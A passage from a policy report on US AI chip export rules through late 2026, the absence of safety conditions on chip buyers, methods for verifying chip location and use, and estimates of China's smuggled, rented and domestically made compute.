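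The government collects the 25 per cent payment through an import tariff, not through the BIS rule, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and they would presumably incur the tariff on arrival, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). If a chip's value at import were $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500. The laboratory test is a security condition, but it also allows the government to collect the tariff.

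The rules for Chinese companies also depend on where the chips will be used. A company in Shanghai can apply to import H200s under the new policy, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia. BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. Few chips had shipped by July 2026, so there has been little chance to see whether Chinese buyers would keep to the terms.

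In March 2026 the administration considered applying something like the Gulf terms more widely. A draft rule would have tied large chip orders to investment in the United States and assurances from the buyer's government, but the administration soon withdrew it. The investment requirement would have been a commercial condition with the same bias towards rich countries. The assurances could have been more useful for safety, because a government can promise to make its developers test their models as easily as it can promise to stop smugglers.

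### The November 2026 rule

BIS took a different approach in the rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. The rule is based mainly on who uses an overseas data centre, and it applies almost everywhere.

Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. This requirement has no exemption for data centres that American companies run abroad. BIS reviews applications case by case. WilmerHale expects more companies to reach this limit than would have reached the low-volume limit in the Diffusion Rule.

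An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites whose network connections let them work as a single pool. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s in each of three European cities. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

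Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' computing power separate. That might leave each site below the limit, but a customer could not easily train one large model across completely separate sites.

The rule also covers work done on a Chinese company's behalf. If a Singaporean start-up rents chips in its own name but uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing, the computing power counts towards the limit. Supplying a Chinese company with models trained on rented chips can count too, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

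#### Who has to check the customers?

BIS leaves most of the checking to chip suppliers. They must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether anyone in China or the other restricted countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Suppliers must also warn buyers who don't need a licence that they will need one if they later serve restricted companies above the limit.

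*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises data-centre owners and their suppliers to ask customers what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models. It also recommends contracts that allow audits and let the company suspend or end the service. The same kind of contract could include a safety condition, though the rule does not require one. The customer would promise to test any frontier model before release, and the data centre could cut off a customer that did not.

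Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face what BIS calls "future export restrictions", which could make it much harder for them to buy their next generation of chips. BIS is relying on their need to keep buying chips.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, because BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese developer, could therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad to choose which videos people see. It would lose the exemption if it also used those chips to write captions, because the definition excludes any system that generates new content.

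The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but Katten point out that this conflicts with BIS's introduction to the rule, under which data centres already serving such systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten recommend confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

The exemption matters for safety conditions because it distinguishes permitted from restricted computing by purpose. In principle, BIS could also exempt developers who pass an independent safety test. But it would need a way to confirm how the chips were being used, and for recommender systems it relies heavily on reports from suppliers.

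#### Licences for six countries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies no matter who will use the chips, unless the recipient is an American company or is owned by one. The Commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and does not need a vote in Congress.

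The exemption lets Microsoft bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft's suppliers must report each month what they shipped, how many chips they sent and who received them. BIS can defend the difference in treatment on security grounds, because it can investigate American companies more easily. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

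When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy. It also considers how well the country's own export controls work and whether its government helps BIS enforce US controls, according to National Law Review (2026). A Thai company with spotless records could lose a sale because Thai customs officers had let other companies' chips through to China. BIS also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

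This BIS review comes closer than any other condition so far to what O'Keefe and Belfield propose, because a company's access to chips depends partly on its government's laws. But BIS judges the government's export controls, not its AI regulation.

Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals involving only entities BIS has approved in advance, but BIS's summary of the rule names only the other five countries. If Holland & Knight are right, the UAE's promotion in July did not give every Emirati company free access, and BIS would still be choosing individual buyers in a country it officially treats as one of its most trusted partners.

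#### Approving the chip designers

Controls on Nvidia's chips would be easy to avoid if a Chinese company could design its own chip and have TSMC make it through a front company. Something like this seems to have happened with Huawei. In 2024 the research company TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, four years after American rules had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the processor for another Chinese designer.

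BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that advanced chips from foreign factories belong in the most tightly controlled class unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers from China, the five newly licensed countries and certain others. Some designers that BIS has not approved can avoid the rule's worldwide licence requirement by meeting the conditions for "authorised" status. An earlier rule in the Federal Register moved a deadline in this approval scheme from April to 31 December 2026.

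These security conditions apply to the factory and the designer, and the buyer of the finished chip may never hear about them. They still matter for any future safety condition, because if an unapproved designer could get equally good chips from TSMC, it could sell them without asking buyers for any promises.

BIS is accepting comments on the whole rule until 19 January 2027 and could amend it afterwards. Holland & Knight and Jones Day still described the rule in its original form on 1 December.

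### How the conditions compare

Sorting the conditions by what they demand gives the following picture. Where a condition has two types, the first is its main one.

| Case | Condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Country tiers and chip quotas | Security, political |
| | Larger quota for governments that align their policies with the United States | Political, security |
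| | Limits on how much computing power a cloud company may place outside allied countries | Security |
| | Guarded sites, vetted staff, protected networks and reports on chips | Security |
| | Licence to export the weights of the largest unpublished models | Security |
| Gulf agreements (from May 2025) | Matching investment in American data centres | Commercial |
| | National security rules closer to American ones | Political, security |
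| | Protection against diversion, and reporting | Security |
| H200 rule for China (January 2026) | Exports of at most half the American volume | Security |
| | American orders first | Commercial, security |
| | Laboratory tests of the chips | Security |
| | Customer checks and limits on passing on weights | Security |
| Tariff on H200-class chips (January 2026) | 25 per cent of the chips' value | Commercial |
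| Draft rule (March 2026, withdrawn) | Investment in the United States | Commercial |
| | Assurances from the buyer's government | Political |
| November 2026 rule | Licence above 12 million TPP for restricted companies, and customer checks | Security |
| | Approval of chip designers | Security |
| | Review of a country's export controls and cooperation | Security, political |
| | Exemption for American companies in the five countries | Commercial, security |

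Some of these labels are debatable. The Biden administration would probably have called its country tiers purely a security measure, and an Indian official might have called them purely political. But no reasonable relabeling would make any of the listed terms a safety condition, because none of them concerns how carefully the buyer develops its models.

### How close did any government come to a safety condition?

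Accounts of these rules do mention safety. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that when BIS created its approval scheme for foreign data centres in October 2024, it required the host government to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the Diffusion Rule as giving chips to those who accept "safety and security mitigations". The rule's detailed duties were about theft, diversion and the location of chips, so "safe" seems to have meant safe from adversaries.

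An agreement involving G42 went further, at least on paper. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances, which Microsoft said covered the "secure, trusted, and responsible" development and use of AI. "Responsible" could include tests of dangerous abilities, but the companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what G42 has to do or whether anyone checks that it does.

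A month later, at an AI summit in Seoul, G42 signed voluntary commitments to publish plans for managing severe risks from its models. This is weak evidence that G42 became more careful because it needed American trust to get chips. OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI signed the same commitments, and OpenAI and Google did not need an export licence to run AI chips in the United States.

The evidence that buyers change their conduct is better for security conditions. G42 had close ties to China, but in late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It also sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Replacing equipment and giving up business partners to keep its access to American technology must have cost G42 far more than safety tests would.

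In July 2025 Malaysia also began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips. Shortly before BIS released the November 2026 rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. The timing suggests that Malaysia was responding to American concern about diversion, although a government might also want these figures to plan its electricity supply. The government could use them to help find the country's largest AI data centres, but not to find out whether anyone there tests a model before releasing it.

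## How could anyone check that a buyer keeps the conditions?

An outsider may want to know who bought a chip, where it is, who is using it, what it is computing, or whether the developer of the resulting model took proper care. Each question is harder to answer with certainty than the one before. A sale leaves documents, and instruments can measure a chip's location, but identifying the user often depends on what a customer tells a cloud company. Outsiders mostly have to infer the kind of computation from indirect signs. Chip readings cannot settle whether a developer took proper care, because that is a judgement about people's work.

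### Who bought the chip?

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Each seller knows its own customer but may never learn who the final user is.

Sellers already check their customers, and the November 2026 rule makes suppliers also check a data centre's own customers. These checks take staff time but no new technology. However, a front company can lie convincingly about who owns it and what the chips are for, and the seller learns nothing about what happens after delivery.

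A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would list chips by serial number. If an inspector found a chip in the wrong country, the registry would show who last reported having it. A government could set one up quickly because it is an ordinary database. Representative Bill Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of each exported AI chip (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need only ten more staff and $12 million through 2031 to carry out the whole Act. But a registry contains only what owners report, so someone still has to check it against the chips.

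### Where is it now?

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways to check that a buyer keeps the conditions: site visits, having the owner mail chips in, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and ping-based location verification, a kind of geolocation, met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

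In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre and more than 17 even by radio. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a smuggled chip can't appear closer than it is, although a slow network may make an honest owner's chip appear too distant. The method is much better at ruling out a country than at identifying a building, since a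 600-kilometre circle around Singapore includes most of Peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software to verify a chip's location was feasible for less than $1 million. Nvidia has since developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use it so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By then, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those Nvidia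 has sold.

To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Site visits did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This strongly supports starting with pings, although the true amount of smuggling is uncertain and Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much of it the checks would deter. He also says pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with site visits.

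The main security problem is that someone who extracted the key from a chip could fake the chip's location, a risk Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Pings also can't reach a data centre that its owner keeps offline, so someone has to visit it.

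### How many chips would an inspector have to see?

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if the owners and host governments let them in, and they would not have to look at every chip. If an owner declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being in its place. The chance of finding at least one gap in a sample of n chips is approximately:

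1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95 per cent. The same sample would do for a million chips, because the size of the site affects the result much less than the share of chips missing. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance, but if 20 per cent were missing, 14 would be enough. This helps with conditions on frontier training, since a diversion large enough to matter would be easy to find. Even at peak speed, a thousand missing H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

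The inspector must choose individual chips at random. If the 100,000 chips sit in about 1,390 racks of 72, checking 300 random chips would mean opening about 270 racks. Suppose the owner had emptied 14 racks, which is about 1 per cent of the chips. An inspector who opened only five racks and checked all 360 chip positions inside would find an empty rack only about 5 per cent of the time. The inspector would still need to investigate any missing chip, because the owner may have sent it for repair.

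If the inspector finds all 300 chips, the owner is unlikely to have moved many elsewhere. But this doesn't show that the chips are being used safely, because their serial numbers would match the registry whether they were forecasting the weather or training a frontier model that nobody will test.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chair whose approval it needed agreed to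 include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to publish the final text and pass the bill.

Under Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that every exported AI chip have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. This could be a ping-based check, a periodic site audit, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and some further tests were met.

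The bill does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" or physical changes to a chip, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Officials might therefore find a smuggled chip but be unable to disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

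Critics disagree about whether the Act asks for too much or too little. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to make customers use Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of feasibility than either statement.

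*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the deadlines are far too long. The first mechanisms would be due within a year, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. Improved mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Rehman has no legal training, but the dates are in the bill's text. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year. A one-year deadline therefore seems reasonable for basic checks, including the time needed to write the rules.

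Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits for this reason. The Act would not forbid surprise audits, so the department could require them in its regulations. The reporting duty has weakened, however. Under the March text, the final rule would include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism could not confirm, but under the June text it only "may" include one.

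The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate also leaves out most of what exporters might spend. The office does not count new licence requirements as a mandate on companies, so its figures don't cover fitting and running the mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that exporters would gain because BIS could approve more sales if it could track the chips.

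### Who is using it, and what is it computing?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or might belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. An inspector can't distinguish these cases by checking the chip's location, and so needs evidence from the data centre's operator or the hardware.

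*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, sorted by whether they monitor computing, verify a claim about it or enforce a limit. Ansari rated each one's readiness from published research and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The ratings are therefore one researcher's reading of the literature and not results of tests. The five monitoring methods are:

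| Method | Readiness | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records, showing chip-hours and equipment used | Usable now | Little, since cloud companies already collect them | They miss chips that owners use themselves |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Staff time and shared records | Customers can divide work between companies |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Little, since sites already have meters | Other heavy computing looks similar |
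| Software that classifies the type of work | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Access to detailed operating data | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| On-chip meters that count operations | Needs research and development | Years of engineering | No working prototype |

A serious weakness of identity checks and billing records is that a customer can divide a training run among several cloud companies. If a customer spread a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over ten companies, each would see only 10²⁵. Training across separate sites is still difficult, but the techniques are improving. Cloud companies could count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. To catch a divided run, they would have to combine their counts.

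Classification software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but most of its alarms could still be false. If a regulator used it to look for 100 training runs among 10,000 computing jobs, and it misclassified 5 per cent of each type, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. The regulator could use the alarms to choose which operators to question, but would need better evidence before cutting off anyone's chip supply.

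Scher and Thiergart compare ways to verify international agreements when a government may be trying to cheat. One is "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its chips were too busy with other work to carry out a forbidden training run. For example, 20,000 H100s provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision needs at least 28 million of them. If the operator could prove that 35 million chip-hours went to permitted work, the remaining 8.2 million would be too few for the run. Inspectors could test the claim by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but nobody has yet built one that would satisfy rival governments.

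They consider limits on data connections especially promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. The limits would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not reveal anyone's code, but inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

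A hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function in or around a chip that reports on its use or limits it, could give more direct evidence. Ansari describes three designs for a meter:

- Thousands of small security circuits across the chip could each stop working when an allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but each would be physically exposed.
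- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case could watch everything entering and leaving the chip. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip down.
- Existing counters on the H100 already record its operations. Adapting them would be cheapest, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they would be the easiest to manipulate.

By one estimate in the taxonomy, on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature, and warns that chipmaking may have become less concentrated by the time they are ready. The taxonomy recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no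 chip is likely to withstand every attack by a state.

Published models can also contain clues about the hardware used to make them. The researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of six models from four Chinese companies, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. His method looks for patterns left by the random numbers that a chip generates before training starts. It was right for all 24 models whose hardware was already public. But it works only on published weights and does not show where the chips were or whether anyone tested the model.

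### Did the developer take proper care?

If two companies carried out identical training runs, and one tested its new model while the other released its model untested, even a perfect meter would give the same reading for both. To tell them apart, an inspector would need evidence from model tests, documents and people.

Scher and Thiergart identify three problems with testing another country's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and choosing tests that work. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could help with the first two. The developer and the tester would both approve the test program, which would run without showing either side the other's secrets. It could also confirm that the model under test had the same weights as the one customers use. Basic versions of this setup may be available soon, though existing chips may not withstand an attack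 by a well-resourced government.

Choosing the right tests is harder. If a model fails to explain how to engineer a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have prompted it poorly. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluations is too immature for testers to verify many important properties, even if the security problems were solved.

Documents can show when a developer ran its tests, who saw the results and why managers approved a release. A regulator could also ask for accident reports and earlier versions of the safety plan. But the developer writes all of these, and an employee may know that managers dropped a test after a bad result even if the final report looks complete. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because they have strong precedents and can cover a wide range of claims. Neither method needs new chips, but employees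 must be able to speak without losing their jobs.

Supplier governments would struggle to collect this evidence abroad themselves. BIS already checks how foreign buyers use American goods, but questioning a laboratory's staff and testing its models would take different expertise and much more access. Even location software has met resistance. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether the software could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. A government with that concern is unlikely to let American officials examine an unreleased model.

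A regulator in the buyer's own country could have the legal power to demand documents and enter offices. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, tests models before release, but it needs the developers' agreement. O'Keefe's worry about leniency towards national champions also applies to local regulators. Private auditors could work under the chip supplier's contract, but if the developer chose and paid them, they would have a reason to please it. The international agencies that Belfield and O'Keefe propose could be more independent, but they do not exist yet.

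The most practical arrangement is probably for the local regulator to do the testing while foreign experts observe and repeat a sample of the tests. Supplier governments would then have some evidence of their own when deciding whether to allow the next order of chips. The buyer's government would also need to protect whistleblowers by law, because an employee who gives test results to a foreign inspector might otherwise be prosecuted for revealing trade or state secrets.

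## How much computing power would escape the conditions?

A buyer that can get AI chips without accepting the suppliers' terms has little reason to let inspectors in. It might buy smuggled chips, rent chips in another country, use chips made in China, or keep running the chips it already has. China is the best test because researchers have tried to measure all four sources there. Their estimates mostly use H100 equivalents, the unit described earlier.

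### Smuggled chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 466,000, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these chips were faster than the H100, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock.

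Epoch made two estimates and blended them. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, and then allows for cases that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If the known cases brought 150,000 H100 equivalents into China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 if investigators detected 80 per cent of it, and 1.5 million if they detected only 10 per cent. Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch varied all these inputs many times in a simulation, which gave a central estimate of 530,000.

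The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It borrowed this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warned that the data was probably unreliable.

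Most of the evidence for the first estimate comes from two cases, which make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 may have reached China, so a trial or a thorough inspection could change its estimate considerably.

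ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents, while Epoch's estimate is 466,000 chips. Measured in H100 equivalents, Epoch's estimate is nearly 50 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family.

Enforcement has not yet kept smuggling small. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Investigators have since broken up several large operations, which may reduce smuggling. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that the new licences for Malaysia and its neighbours would help but also push smugglers into other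 countries.

Even Epoch's low figure of 290,000 is more than 14 times the size of a cluster that could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But the smuggled chips are not all in one place, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them. A Chinese developer could probably still gather enough for a frontier model, but would face more breakdowns and delays than a lawful buyer.

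### Rented chips

ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips outside China supply two-fifths of the country's AI compute. This figure appears to be rounded up generously from its earlier count, in which Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 36 per cent. The range for rented chips is 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would put their share between 25 and 50 per cent if the other sources stay at their central values.

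ChinaTalk reached this figure by estimating the size of known clusters from company reports, tender documents and news stories, and adding an allowance for unreported clusters. The largest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, where the American cloud company Oracle serves ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

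*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide after subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and capacity that American frontier developers use. It therefore measures the capacity available to any renter, which is little guide to how much Chinese companies actually rent. The lower figure is the total of reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's estimate of one million is consistent with this, though both counts rely heavily on press reports.

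Most known deals involve much less computing power than a million H100s. The Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, so it would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's estimate. A few very large clusters like the one in Johor could also account for much of that total.

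Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that large-scale training is possible this way, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. But training requires fast connections between the chips in a cluster, and the engineers giving instructions can be thousands of kilometres away. China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

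Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in the region for five to seven years. The November 2026 rule could end some of these contracts, but it does not apply inside the United States. McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Johor to northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department closes this gap.

Rented chips are much easier to bring under a safety condition than smuggled ones. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, and the chips stay in its own building. The million rented H100 equivalents escape safety conditions today because no government has applied any to cloud companies.

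### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce an estimated 23 million H100 equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

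Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, makes a more flattering claim. He says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu gave no sales figures, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia has hardly been selling there. Nvidia's H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of its financial year. But Xu concedes that Huawei cannot meet the demand.

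#### How good are the chips?

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and Huawei to remain three or four years behind until at least 2030.

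The gap is smaller for some uses. A chip generating an answer often spends more time fetching the model's weights than doing arithmetic, so the speed of its memory matters more. One version of the Ascend 950 moves 4 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. If it costs half as much, as Epoch assumes, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

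#### SMIC's yields

SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's processors and has not published its yields for them. Huawei's designs offer a clue. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei made them smaller because too many of the larger ones would have had defects. A simple formula shows how strongly size affects yield:

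yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Epoch assumes, as an example, that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. With the same density of defects, about 35 per cent of chips would work at 400 square millimetres and only 18 per cent at 665. Manufacturers can often switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Still, the calculation shows why Huawei might accept a smaller, slower chip to get many more working ones.

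Processors may no longer be the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei relied on stockpiled TSMC processors through 2024 and 2025, but forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to replace them.

#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of one recent type. Huawei ships memory of its own design but won't say who makes it.

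Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Its estimate for the year's Ascend chips breaks down as follows:

| Memory in the chip | Ascend chips, 2026 | H100 equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
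| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 | 370,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's new computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. The 240,000 in the last row may also be too high because it is hard to reconcile with the report that no Chinese company makes this memory in volume.

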